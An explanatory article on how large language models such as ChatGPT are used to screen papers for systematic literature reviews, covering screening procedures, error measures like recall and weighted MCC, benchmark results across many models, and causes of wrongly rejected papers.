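# Threats to validity when a language model such as ChatGPT screens and votes on papers for a systematic literature review

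## How papers are screened, and where a language model enters

A systematic review is a literature review that finds, selects and combines studies by rules fixed and reported in advance. Software engineers usually call it a systematic literature review. It tries to answer a defined question, such as whether a drug prevents strokes or whether pair programming reduces defects, from all the relevant research. Medical bodies base treatment guidelines on such reviews, and researchers use them to decide which studies still need doing. In the last few years, review teams have begun to use large language models for part of the selection. These are programs, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, that produce text in reply to written instructions.

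Systematic reviews grew out of distrust of the older kind of review, in which one expert surveyed a field. *GUEST* (Kitchenham, Pizard and colleagues, 2026), a set of guidelines for using generative AI in software engineering reviews, lists the problems with that approach: the expert's biases and gaps in knowledge, the inclusion of poor studies, and errors in copying and combining results. Systematic reviews involve much more work, including having several people do the same task, to make these errors easier to catch.

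*Enhancing the quality of systematic reviews and meta-analyses* (Strawbridge, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual order of work. The team writes and publicly registers a protocol containing the question and the methods, including the eligibility criteria, which are the written rules for including or excluding a paper. The team then searches several databases, merges the results and removes duplicates. This can leave thousands of records, each usually a title and an abstract. Reviewers screen these in two passes. They first discard papers that are plainly irrelevant, judging by the title and abstract, then fetch the full text of the rest and decide again. They extract data from the remaining papers and judge each study's risk of bias, meaning the weaknesses in its design that could distort its results. Finally, they synthesize the results, either by pooling them statistically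 (a meta-analysis) or by giving a structured account in words, and rate how certain the evidence is.

The later steps of a review use only the papers that pass screening, and good statistics cannot recover a paper that screening excluded. In *Chapter 1* of the handbook of Cochrane, an international network that produces health reviews, Lasserson, Thomas and Higgins (2024) warn that a review can introduce its own bias by failing to identify "an unbiased (and preferably complete) set of studies".

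Screening is also dull, since reviewers ask the same question of several thousand abstracts. A full review often takes more than two years from the publication of its protocol, according to Cumpston, Flemyng and colleagues (2024) in *Chapter I* of the same handbook. Screening is an obvious place to save some of that time.

### Two readers and a rule for disagreements

Applying eligibility criteria requires judgement. If a criterion requires "an evaluation with practitioners", for example, reviewers must decide whether a survey of graduate students with part-time programming jobs counts, and the abstract may not even mention the jobs. A guide from Queen's University Library quotes the US Institute of Medicine as saying that even with explicit criteria, "decisions on including particular studies can be subjective".

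The standard remedy is a second reader. Cochrane's *Selecting studies to include in the review (C39-C42)* requires at least two people to decide independently whether each study is eligible, and the team to define in advance how it will resolve disagreements. This is meant to reduce mistakes and keep one person's biases from determining the selection. Kitchenham and colleagues also have the reviewers try the criteria on a random selection of papers before the real screening, to check that they all understand the criteria the same way.

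Readers need to screen independently because their disagreements reveal mistakes. A second reader who can see the first reader's decision may simply go along with it, leaving a mistake unnoticed. When the readers disagree, they discuss the record or a third reviewer decides. *4.2.6 Selection of studies*, in JBI's review manual, allows either method. If both readers exclude the same relevant paper, there is no disagreement to reveal the mistake.

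The standards differ on when two people must screen each paper. JBI asks for two or more reviewers at both passes. Cochrane calls a second person desirable but not mandatory at the title-and-abstract pass, and requires two only for the inclusion decision. In software engineering, Kitchenham and colleagues expect two independent people in any formal systematic review, but note that mapping studies (which describe the research in a field without weighing its evidence) and rapid reviews often use a looser rule. In practice, Strawbridge and colleagues, who edit a psychiatry journal, report that they frequently see a single reviewer do all the screening, or a second reviewer check only a small share, such as 10%.

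Some teams use the model in place of a careful second reader, while others use it where they would have had no second reader. A fair comparison is different in each case.

### Three ways to give a model a vote

The review team writes a prompt containing the eligibility criteria, adds one record, and asks the model for a decision. A script repeats this for every record. The team usually asks for "include" or "exclude", but sometimes asks for a score and then picks a cut-off. Sometimes the model returns no usable answer. Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd (2025), in *LLM4SCREENLIT*, a set of recommendations for evaluating this kind of screening, advise counting such a record as included and passing it to a person, because a review team would do the same with a paper it could not classify.

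In one arrangement, the model works alongside people. Kitchenham and colleagues consider replacing one of the usual two researchers with one or more tools, and ask how the team would then settle disagreements. This is harder with a model than between two people, who can explain what they saw in an abstract until one of them concedes. A model can also give an explanation when asked, but its makers have optimised it for fluent, plausible text, and the explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. If the one remaining human settles every dispute, the model can only prompt that person to look again. Its vote carries more weight only if another person arbitrates. A team can also keep both human readers and add the model as an extra one, which saves no labour but may recover a paper that both people excluded.

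Reviewers can also ask one model the same question several times. Language models are non-deterministic, meaning they can give different answers to the same input, partly because they choose words with some randomness. Setting the "temperature", the parameter that controls this randomness, close to zero makes the output more consistent. Kitchenham and colleagues recommend running the final prompt at least twice and marking any record with inconsistent answers for further assessment. Repetition helps find records on which the model gives inconsistent answers, but it doesn't help with a paper that the model rejects every time.

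A team can also have several models screen each record. Different companies trained these models on different but overlapping text, so the team hopes they will miss different papers. Madeyski and colleagues treat all such combinations, with one human or none, as alternative screening processes that a team should test against each other.

Screening with more than one vote per record needs a voting rule. A union rule keeps a record if any voter votes to keep it, a majority rule if most do, and a unanimity rule only if all do. Union loses the fewest relevant papers but leaves the most irrelevant ones to read, and unanimity does the reverse.

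### Counting the errors

An evaluator scores a screener, human or machine, by comparing its decisions with a reference standard, the decisions the evaluator treats as correct. These usually come from human reviewers. A false negative is a relevant paper that the screener excluded, and a false positive is an irrelevant paper that it kept.

Take a search that returns 2,000 records, of which 100 are relevant. A screener keeps 90 of the relevant ones and loses 10. Of the 1,900 irrelevant records it excludes 1,615 and keeps 285. Four ratios describe this result:

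- Recall is the share of relevant papers kept: 90 of 100, or 90%. Medical papers call it sensitivity.
- Specificity is the share of irrelevant papers excluded: 1,615 of 1,900, or 85%.
- Precision is the share of kept papers that are relevant: 90 of 375, or 24%.
- Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct: 1,705 of 2,000, or 85%.

Precision is low despite the 85% specificity because irrelevant records outnumber relevant ones by 19 to 1. A 15% error rate among the irrelevant records therefore produces nearly three times as many false positives as there are relevant papers.

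The same imbalance makes accuracy a misleading measure. A screener that excluded every record without reading it would find no relevant papers, yet it would be right about all 1,900 irrelevant ones and score 95%, ten points higher than the screener in the example. The table compares both with a third, stricter screener, also invented for illustration.

| Screener | Relevant kept | Relevant lost | Irrelevant kept | Recall | Specificity | Precision | Accuracy |
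|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 90 | 10 | 285 | 90% | 85% | 24% | 85% |
| Excludes everything | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0% | 100% | undefined | 95% |
| Stricter | 60 | 40 | 38 | 60% | 98% | 61% | 96% |

Teams that check a model's rejections often also report the false omission rate, which is the share of excluded records that were relevant. In the example, 10 of the 1,625 excluded records were relevant, a rate of 0.6%. The rate is low even though those ten papers are a tenth of all the relevant ones.

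Errors in the reference standard affect all these figures. Human screeners miss papers too, and when a model correctly keeps a paper that they wrongly excluded, its decision counts as a false positive.

### What each error costs

A false positive at the title-and-abstract pass creates extra work for a reviewer, who has to fetch the full text, read enough to see that the paper does not belong, and remove it. This happens 285 times in the example, but these errors do not affect the review's conclusions.

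A false negative, a relevant paper wrongly excluded on title and abstract, usually goes unchecked because nobody opens the full text. Reporting rules make the error even harder to notice. Cochrane requires a table of the papers that looked eligible but were later excluded, with at least one explicit reason for each, but only a count of the records excluded on title and abstract. Unless the team publishes its screening file, a reader who would have recognised the missing paper therefore has no list to check. The team may still find the paper by chance, through another paper's reference list or a peer reviewer who knows it.

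Which screener looks better can depend on how many wasted readings one lost paper counts as. Madeyski and colleagues suggest ten as a default, but admit that they have no independent rationale for the number. One of the evaluations they surveyed used thirty. At ten to one, the screener in the example has a weighted total of 285 + 10 × 10 = 385 and the stricter one 38 + 10 × 40 = 438, so the less strict screener looks better. At five to one, the totals are 335 and 238, and the stricter one looks better. The totals are equal at a ratio slightly above eight.

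Madeyski and colleagues build this asymmetry into a single score. They start from the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely a screener's decisions track the reference standard. With TP and TN for the relevant papers kept and the irrelevant ones excluded, and FP and FN for the two errors, it is

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

The coefficient is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for guessing. For the screener that excludes everything, the formula divides by zero and gives no score. But the coefficient treats the two errors alike, so the stricter screener scores higher, at 0.59 against 0.42 for the screener in the example. Their weighted version counts every relevant paper ten times, in both TP and FN, before applying the formula. The screener in the example then scores higher, at 0.73 against 0.67.

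No single ratio will suit every review. Madeyski and colleagues want the people who depend on a review to help set the ratio, and note that gaps may matter less in a scoping review, which surveys what exists on a topic, than in a formal systematic review. Missing a rigorous study also does more damage than missing a badly flawed one. A false positive does little harm only if a competent person then screens the full text. If a model makes that decision too, an irrelevant paper can go straight into the synthesis.

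### Four kinds of validity

A threat to validity is an aspect of a study's method that could make its conclusions wrong. Software engineering papers commonly sort these threats into four kinds, and a language model that screens papers can introduce threats of each kind.

Construct validity concerns whether a study captures what it claims to study. For example, a team might prompt the model to keep papers with an industrial evaluation. If the model keeps abstracts that contain the word "industrial" and drops those that only name a company, the team will have selected papers by their wording but will describe them as papers with industrial evaluations.

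Internal validity concerns whether a result comes from the evidence or from the way the researchers handled it. The threat here is selection bias, where some kinds of paper are systematically more likely to enter the review than others. Suppose that 70 of the 100 relevant papers in the example report a benefit and 30 do not. If the ten lost papers are a random draw, about 70% of the remaining papers will still report a benefit. If all ten come from the papers that found none, the figure rises to 78%. Recall, the usual score, is 90% in both cases, so it cannot be used to detect the bias. Kitchenham and colleagues worry about bias against studies in languages other than English, and against studies by women or by authors with non-European-sounding names. They say this needs testing, since they know of no peer-reviewed work that measures it for screening in software engineering.

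External validity concerns whether a finding holds outside the setting that produced it. A team may read that a model had high recall on a set of published medical reviews and rely on the model for a new question in software engineering, where authors use terms less uniformly. The published recall may also be inflated, because the model's training text may have included those reviews and their lists of included papers. Since the test, the provider may have changed the service, with or without announcing it.

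Conclusion validity concerns whether the data support the researchers' inference, given chance and unreliable measurement. Non-determinism can weaken it because a second run of the same prompt over the same 2,000 records may keep a somewhat different 90 relevant papers. If a pooled result depends on a few studies, that difference could change the answer to the review's question. When Kitchenham and colleagues examine threats to their own work, they consider reliability in place of conclusion validity and ask whether other researchers who repeated the process would get similar results. A team that ran its model only once cannot tell whether repeating its selection would give similar results.

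## How many papers ChatGPT and later models wrongly keep or drop

Researchers began measuring these errors within months of ChatGPT's release. Most take a finished review whose team saved its screening decisions, give a model the same records, and count how often its answers differ from the team's.

### The first tests of ChatGPT

Syriani, David and Kumar (2023), in *Assessing the Ability of ChatGPT to Screen Articles for Systematic Reviews*, tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on five software engineering reviews between April and June 2023. They gave the model a short description of each review's topic instead of its eligibility criteria, and told it to be lenient: "I prefer including papers by mistake rather than excluding them by mistake."

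Recall averaged 0.74 but ranged from 0.33 to 0.95. It was highest in an updated review of collaborative modelling, where the model kept 54 of 57 relevant papers but also more than half of the irrelevant ones. It was lowest in a review of modelling on mobile devices, where the model kept 18 of 55 relevant papers. The human reviewers had initially disagreed on 53% of the records in that review, compared with 3% to 24% in the other four. Syriani and colleagues suspect that the model made mistakes there for the same reasons the reviewers disagreed.

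They nonetheless concluded that ChatGPT rarely misses relevant papers. That conclusion relies on the share of exclusions that were correct, which was 98.8% in their largest review. But 94% of the records in that review were irrelevant, so the share would have been high even if ChatGPT had excluded records at random. ChatGPT wrongly excluded 13% of the relevant papers in that review.

The wording of the prompt accounts for some of the spread. Syriani's group published a second version of the study in 2024, which Madeyski and colleagues reanalysed using the best prompt for each review. On the mobile-devices review, GPT-3.5 Turbo kept 47 of the 55 relevant papers instead of 18. This somewhat overstates how well the model would do in practice, because a team starting a new review cannot know which prompt will score best.

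Felizardo and colleagues (2024) tested ChatGPT with GPT-4 on two software engineering reviews, of 134 and 448 records. Average accuracy was 80.7%. According to the counts that Madeyski and colleagues reprint, the model dropped about a quarter of the relevant papers in each review (16 of 64 and 35 of 148). It kept 17 of 70 irrelevant papers in the first review and 27 of 300 in the second. The model had rated each record on a scale, and lowering the cut-off by one point reduced the relevant papers dropped in the second review from 35 to 20 but increased the irrelevant papers kept from 27 to 68.

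Felizardo and colleagues also followed the lost papers through full-text screening. Only 2 of the 16 and 4 of the 35 still counted as lost afterwards, presumably because the human reviewers had rejected most of the others once they read them. Madeyski and colleagues reply that the later stages explain the lower count and the model deserves no credit for it. That is fair as a judgement of the model, but the finished reviews would have missed six papers rather than 51. Any test that scores a model against title-and-abstract decisions, including the much larger one that followed, can likewise overstate how many papers a finished review would miss.

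### Nine models on 24 reviews

In *SESR-Eval*, Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2025) checked the published data files of 169 software engineering reviews and found 24 with usable title-and-abstract decisions. They removed 5,418 records whose abstracts they could not find. That left 34,528, of which 4,197 (12%) were relevant. Each model received one record at a time, along with the review's criteria. The prompt was otherwise the same for every review and included no worked examples.

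The nine models tested were OpenAI's o3-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral's Ministral 8B. The two smallest were of little use, because Ministral 8B kept almost every record and about four in five of the records GPT-4.1 nano kept were irrelevant.

The other seven lost between 34% and 58% of the relevant papers. GPT-4o lost the fewest, about 1,400, but kept about 4,100 irrelevant records. GPT-4.1 mini lost about 2,400 and kept about 1,200.

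Huotala and colleagues required a useful screener to reach at least 95% recall, with about half of the kept records relevant. No model met this standard. They also asked the models to rate papers from 1 to 7 so that they could move the cut-off, but every gain in recall lowered precision. Only one review met the standard at any cut-off, and all of its records were relevant, so a model could not wrongly keep anything. Even the most expensive model cost less than $40 per review, so cost was not the obstacle.

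### Three measures, three different winners

Madeyski and colleagues reanalysed the individual decisions in this benchmark to see which model a team would choose under different measures. On the largest review, a different model scored best on each of three measures: accuracy, the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) and their cost-weighted version of the MCC. That review covers the detection of similar and copied source code and has 9,695 records, 515 of them relevant.

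| Model | Relevant lost | Irrelevant kept | Accuracy | MCC | Weighted MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 326 (63.3%) | 213 | 94.4% | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 226 (43.9%) | 331 | 94.3% | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 30 (5.8%) | 1,743 | 81.7% | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 10 (1.9%) | 7,598 | 21.5% | 0.09 | 0.23 |

The plain coefficient treats the two errors alike, while the weighted one counts every relevant paper *w* times. Written out, it is

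WMCC = (w·TP × TN − FP × w·FN) / √((w·TP + FP)(w·TP + w·FN)(TN + FP)(TN + w·FN)).

With *w* set to 10, the 515 relevant papers count as 5,150, against 9,180 irrelevant ones. For GPT-4o this gives

(4,850 × 7,437 − 1,743 × 300) / √(6,593 × 5,150 × 9,180 × 7,737) = 0.72.

GPT-4o comes out ahead when the relevant papers recovered are weighed against the irrelevant records read. A team that used it instead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet would recover 296 more relevant papers and read 1,530 more irrelevant records, about five for each extra paper. Switching from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 nano would recover another 20 papers, but the team would have to read nearly 300 more irrelevant records for each one.

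In 12 of the 22 reviews for which both coefficients exist, the model that scored best on the weighted coefficient was not the one that scored best on the plain coefficient, and each time it lost fewer papers. A weight of about 2.7 was enough to change the best model in half of those 12 reviews, and 6.4 was enough in all 12, so the result does not depend on a weight as high as ten.

The weighted coefficient rewards correct exclusions as well as penalising errors, so it can clearly favour one cut-off even when the weighted errors are almost equal. In the first of Felizardo's two reviews, the stricter cut-off lost 16 papers and wrongly kept 17, while the looser one lost 14 and wrongly kept 35. If each lost paper counts as ten wrongly kept ones, the totals are 177 and 175, yet the coefficient is 0.33 for the stricter cut-off and 0.20 for the looser one. A team that mainly wants to avoid missing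 papers should therefore look at the number lost as well as the score.

GPT-4o lost 34% across all 24 reviews with the same prompt, so the 5.8% loss in this review is not typical. Madeyski and colleagues chose the review as their most striking example, and they already had the correct answers when they identified GPT-4o as the best model.

### Eight newer models

Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and language models have improved quickly at many other tasks. Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2026), in *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*, repeated the experiment about 18 months after the first run. They used the highest-scoring model from each of eight companies on a public leaderboard: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Z.AI's GLM 5.1, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.20 Beta, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6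 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Only Qwen 3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro ran on the full benchmark, because running the other six models would have cost an estimated $6,500. The table compares all eight with the seven larger models from the first experiment on the same 5% sample, which has 1,726 records, about 360 of them relevant. One column pools all the records, and the other averages across the 24 reviews, so that small reviews count as much as large ones.

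| Model | Relevant lost | Precision | MCC, pooled | MCC, average of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Older** | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 128 (36%) | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4.1 | 141 (39%) | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 152 (42%) | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| o3-mini | 179 (50%) | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 200 (56%) | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 207 (58%) | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
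| GPT-4.1 mini | 210 (59%) | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| **Newer** | | | | |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 185 (52%) | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 200 (56%) | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 209 (58%) | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.5 | 213 (59%) | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 214 (60%) | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 217 (61%) | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 221 (62%) | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
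| GLM 5.1 | 239 (67%) | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.34 |

The coefficient rose from 0.347 for the older models to 0.365 for the newer ones when averaged over reviews, but fell from 0.433 to 0.412 when pooled over records. Both changes are small compared with the uncertainty. Claude Opus 4.7, the best model by both measures, has a 95% interval of 0.32 to 0.46 for its average over reviews.

The average hardly changed because the newer models' higher precision nearly offset their lower recall in the plain coefficient. Averaged over reviews, precision was 0.67 for the newer models and 0.60 for the older ones, while recall was 0.48 and 0.58. The change is still bad for a review team, because the newer models missed 59% of the relevant papers in the sample and the older ones missed 49%. Claude Opus 4.7 narrowly beats GPT-4o on the plain coefficient, 0.46 to 0.44. If relevant papers count ten times as much,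 the coefficient estimated from each model's recall and precision is roughly 0.35 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.43 for GPT-4o.

It is not yet known why better models do not screen better. Huotala and colleagues suggest three explanations, which they did not test: abstracts may contain too little information, human reviewers may know things about a review's purpose that prompts leave out, and disagreement among reviewers may limit how high any model can score.

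Their set-up may also have worsened the newer models' results. Six of the eight ran at "low" reasoning effort, which limits how much a model reasons before it answers, so Huotala and colleagues call those results a lower bound. The two that ran at higher settings, Qwen 3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro, did no better than the others overall, though they wrongly dropped the fewest papers.

The sample is also weak because one review, on code comment research, contributed only one relevant paper among its 104 records (about 1%). Every model kept that paper, so recall for the review was 100%. On the full benchmark, the models lost 73% of the same review's relevant papers. Averaging over reviews gives that one paper as much weight as dozens of relevant papers in another review. The pooled figures are less affected by this, and they show no gain.

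### Why the review matters more than the model

The share of relevant papers lost varies more with the topic of the review than with the choice of model. On the full benchmark, the seven older and two newer models lost between 34% and 58% of the relevant papers. Averaged over those nine models, the loss in individual reviews ranged from 18% in a review of machine learning for predicting software defects to 85% in one about building minimum viable products (early versions that a company releases to test demand). In the second review, the coefficient was −0.11, slightly worse than guessing.

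Huotala and colleagues also fitted a regression that predicts whether a decision is correct from the model and the review. Switching from the best model to the worst cut the odds of a correct decision by about a third, while switching from the easiest review to the hardest cut them by a factor of several hundred. The second figure exaggerates the contrast because nearly all the records in the easiest review are irrelevant, so a strict model is almost always right, while all the records in the hardest are relevant, so every exclusion is a mistake. The range of losses across reviews, 18% to 85%, is a fairer comparison, and it is still much wider than the range between models.

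To test whether the wording of the criteria was causing errors, Huotala and colleagues rewrote the criteria for seven reviews with poor results. They spelled out abbreviations, split criteria that combined several conditions, turned negative criteria into positive ones and added definitions from the original articles. They also deleted criteria that couldn't be checked from an abstract, such as the year of publication. Then they ran the eight newer models again on the 448 sampled records from these reviews.

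It helped a little, reducing the average number of relevant papers the models lost from 95 to 89 out of 107. DeepSeek V4 Pro improved most, from 95 lost papers to 74, and no other model recovered more than eight. The average coefficient fell from 0.12 to 0.11. These scores are very poor even by the benchmark's standards, partly because Huotala and colleagues had chosen difficult reviews.

Using a script to combine the answers also excluded some relevant papers. In this experiment the models judged only the separate criteria and the script computed the verdict, so one wrong answer could exclude a paper. On the whole sample, the eight models lost on average ten more of the relevant papers with this method and its revised prompt than when they gave an overall verdict themselves.

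Since the wording explains so little, the results may vary because the papers themselves differ. In seven of the 24 reviews, the models dropped 73% or more of the relevant papers, and in four of those seven, most of the records were relevant. Database searches rarely return such a high share of relevant papers, so someone had probably filtered the records before the recorded decision, perhaps using more than the abstract. Huotala and colleagues accept that some of the human decisions may rest on more than the title and abstract. Earlier filtering cannot be the whole explanation, because the models dropped only 21% of the papers in another review where every record was relevant.

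### How far the models agree

A second model helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Huotala and colleagues compared the decisions of the same nine models on the full benchmark, using a statistic called Gwet's AC1:

AC1 = (pₐ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₐ is the share of records on which two models agree and pₑ is the share on which they would be expected to agree by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement. The average over all pairs was 0.864. The lowest value was 0.813, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, and the highest 0.938, for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.6 Plus.

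An AC1 of 0.864 means here that two models made the same decision on roughly nine records in ten. Much of that agreement is on plainly irrelevant records. Two screeners that each kept a random 14% of the records, about the average for these models, would agree on 76% of them. AC1 therefore does not measure how often two models drop the same relevant paper. But models that agree this much and score this poorly must share many of their errors, and Huotala and colleagues expect little benefit from combining them.

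Agreement varied far more on individual criteria. The models almost always agreed on whether a paper was in English (AC1 above 0.9), but AC1 was 0.065 on whether a paper was mainly about software products rather than hardware.

Rewriting a rule sometimes left the models disagreeing about part of it. In a review of software prototyping, one exclusion rule covered papers that merely describe a prototype, papers not in English and several other cases, and agreement among the newer models on this rule was 0.475. Splitting it into separate rules produced perfect agreement on language but agreement of 0.416 on describing prototypes, a disagreement that the easier language condition had obscured.

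### Higher recall in medicine

Several medical studies from 2026 report much better results. According to the summary by Huotala and colleagues, Qiu and colleagues (2026) reached 100% recall and between 85.6% and 93% specificity in health technology assessment, the field that advises health systems on which treatments to fund. Serretti (2026) ran gpt-oss-20b, a model small enough for a local computer, on three medical reviews and reported F1 scores of 98.9%, 76.0% and 83.6%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so a score of 98.9% requires both to be above 97%. Llama 4 Maverick had the best pooled F1 on the full software engineering benchmark, at 53%.

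The criteria and the abstracts may explain part of the difference. Medical reviews often select papers by patient group, treatment and type of trial, and medical abstracts usually state all three. A software engineering criterion may instead be whether a topic plays "an important part" in a paper. Syriani and colleagues also note that abstracts in medicine are much better structured than those in software engineering, which can leave out essential information.

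However, recall can be low even in medical reviews. Delgado-Chaves and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, on reviews in physiotherapy, neurology and digital health. Madeyski and colleagues counted 46 of the 54 combinations of model and review in which the model missed more than half of the relevant papers. Behrouzian and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 abstracts from Cochrane reviews and found recall between 0.32 and 0.72 for GPT-5.1 and between 0.18 and 0.92 for the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

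Tuning the prompt probably matters more. Qiu and colleagues adjusted their settings on one study, using 1,000 abstracts, and then checked them on two others, which is sound because the final test did not reuse the tuning records. Józwiak and colleagues (2026) worked with 100 papers on which models disagreed most, and tuning their prompts raised recall by 3.7% to 37.1%, depending on the model. Gemini 3 Flash did best of the models they compared, with 91% accuracy, ahead of the far more expensive GPT-5.2. The software engineering benchmark used one untuned prompt for all 24 reviews.

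Trying many prompts does not guarantee accurate screening. Adam and colleagues (2026) tested 515 prompts with Llama and Mistral models on four medical reviews. Recall was 83.6%, but precision was 18.5%. The prompt they judged best kept 72.2% of the relevant papers and excluded 66.1% of the irrelevant ones.

The medical studies also cover few reviews each, so their results depend more on which reviews they happened to include. The three easiest reviews in the software engineering benchmark lost 18%, 19% and 21% of their relevant papers. A study of only those three would have reported recall of about 80%, whereas the average over all 24 was 51%. None of these studies ran the same model and prompt on both medical and software engineering reviews, so nobody yet knows how much of the gap comes from the field and how much from the tuning.

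### When the model may have seen the answers

A test on a published review may overstate a model's recall if the review was in the model's training data, a problem researchers call contamination. Companies seldom disclose their training data, so outsiders can rarely rule contamination out.

All 24 reviews in the software engineering benchmark were public years before the benchmark, which appeared in October 2025 with every decision labelled. Huotala and colleagues think contamination is unlikely to have affected their results, because models that had learned the answers should have improved by more than they did. This argument is reasonable but does not rule out a small effect, which would have raised the scores and made the reported losses smaller than the true ones. But contamination could also explain part of the high medical scores wherever a model was tested on an older review.

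Few evaluations test a model on reviews it has not seen. Madeyski and colleagues surveyed 29 evaluations and found only one retrospective test, by Tran and colleagues (2023), that used reviews published after the model's release. Tran and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 Turbo on 22,666 records from five medical reviews. Recall was 97.1%, so a model can find nearly all the relevant papers in unseen reviews. But specificity was 37.7%, so it also kept more than six in ten of the irrelevant records.

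Madeyski and colleagues also checked whether contamination could explain why the plain and weighted coefficients rank models differently. They used data from Delgado-Chaves and colleagues, including a 2021 neurology review that most of the models could have seen in training. The two coefficients ranked a pair of models in opposite order in 28 of 153 comparisons on that review, but in only 3 of 231 on the other two. They argue that a model that had memorized the answers would make fewer errors of either kind, so such reversals should become rarer. The result supports their case for a weighted measure, but it does not show how much contamination raises recall.

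A more direct safeguard is to test models on papers that nobody has yet screened. Mäntylä and colleagues (2026) had researchers who had written earlier software engineering reviews screen new papers by hand, then compared their decisions with the models'. Huotala and colleagues report that the models' performance was modest in this test too.

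## Why a model rejects a relevant paper

Recall does not explain why a model lost particular papers. To find out, someone has to read the rejected papers alongside the criteria.

### 108 disagreements in six reviews

*Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues, 2026) did this for six software engineering reviews, three published and three unpublished or still in progress. It used 1,044 records, with 100 to 445 per review. In four reviews, two or more people screened the records and agreed on each decision, while a single researcher decided in the other two. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini then screened the same records and gave a short reason for each answer. Only the review on time pressure in software projects used papers that had appeared after the original review. Agreement between people and models was lowest there, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement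 corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.52, compared with a high of 0.77.

The researchers collected all 108 cases in which any model disagreed with the people and grouped them by apparent cause. They attributed five to human error, and in four of those, people had missed a relevant paper that a model found. The table shows the other 103.

| Apparent cause | Relevant, rejected | Irrelevant, kept | Example |
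|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong topic inferred, or rule misapplied | 14 | 22 | A paper on generating tests with a language model, rejected as a paper about testing AI |
| Key term read too narrowly or too broadly | 12 | 7 | A study at Volvo Trucks, rejected as not from the "software industry" |
| Deciding information missing from the abstract | 10 | 3 | An effort-estimation paper whose abstract does not mention expert judgement |
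| Importance of the topic misjudged | 5 | 18 | A paper on testing, code generation and bug fixing, rejected for not being solely about testing |
| Criteria combined wrongly | 4 | 0 | A paper that met one of two alternative criteria, rejected for not meeting both |
| Too much weight on a keyword | 0 | 8 | A diabetes paper, kept because it mentions open-source software for insulin delivery |

A paper counts as rejected even if only one model rejected it, so a team that kept every paper chosen by either model would have lost fewer than 45.

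Many of the disputed terms seemed obvious to the review teams. In the time-pressure review, the researchers counted effort estimation, security audits and user interface design as software development tasks, but their criteria did not say so, and a model did not count them. In a review of women in open-source projects, the models rejected seven papers because of how they interpreted "participation".

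When an abstract left out the deciding fact, the human screeners usually kept the paper to check the full text, whereas the models often rejected it. For example, both models rejected a paper that mentioned time pressure in a single vague sentence about its results. In an extreme case reported in *Leveraging prompt-driven generative AI for systematic reviews in digital psychiatry*, GPT-5 in its "Auto" mode applied the criteria so strictly to borderline and mixed-design studies that it excluded every article.

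Some mistakes were logical errors. One exclusion criterion in the time-pressure review read "The task studied is not a software development task." Gemini often gave a correct reason but the wrong decision, probably because it had to exclude a paper when a negative statement was true. The researchers were partly to blame for the four papers lost through wrongly combined criteria. A paper in that review had to meet only one of two inclusion criteria, but the models usually required both. Mäntylä and colleagues found these losses when they had the model answer each criterion separately and used a script to apply the "or". They recommend this approach for other reviews too, although it lost more relevant papers in the larger benchmark.

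The researchers grouped the cases by cause using their own interpretation, based partly on reasons the models gave. They discussed the cases until they agreed, and did not measure how often independent coders would have chosen the same cause.

### Missing knowledge and misread criteria

Matsui, Utsumi and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Comparable Sensitivity of Large Language Models in Identifying Eligible Studies*, examined wrong rejections one by one. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the 4,527 records from two of their own reviews of treatments for bipolar disorder. The models checked the type of study, then the patients, then the treatment and its comparison, and a record had to pass all three checks. The prompt included an instruction to keep a record if the answer was "difficult to determine".

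People had sent 126 of these records to full-text screening. GPT-3.5 rejected 7 of them and GPT-4 rejected 18. Matsui and colleagues reread the abstracts and decided that 2 of GPT-3.5's rejections and 13 of GPT-4's were justified, which left 5 mistakes by each model. This check favours the models, because the team reconsidered its own decisions only where they counted against a model. Neither model rejected any of the 15 records used in the meta-analyses.

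The team then asked the models for their reasons. GPT-3.5 had rejected two randomised trials because the abstracts did not specify whether the researchers had assigned individuals or whole groups to treatments, although a specialist would normally assume individuals. It had rejected two more because the patients also had an anxiety disorder or alcohol dependence, and one because it included patients with another mood disorder. Matsui and colleagues attribute these mistakes to a lack of knowledge about the field.

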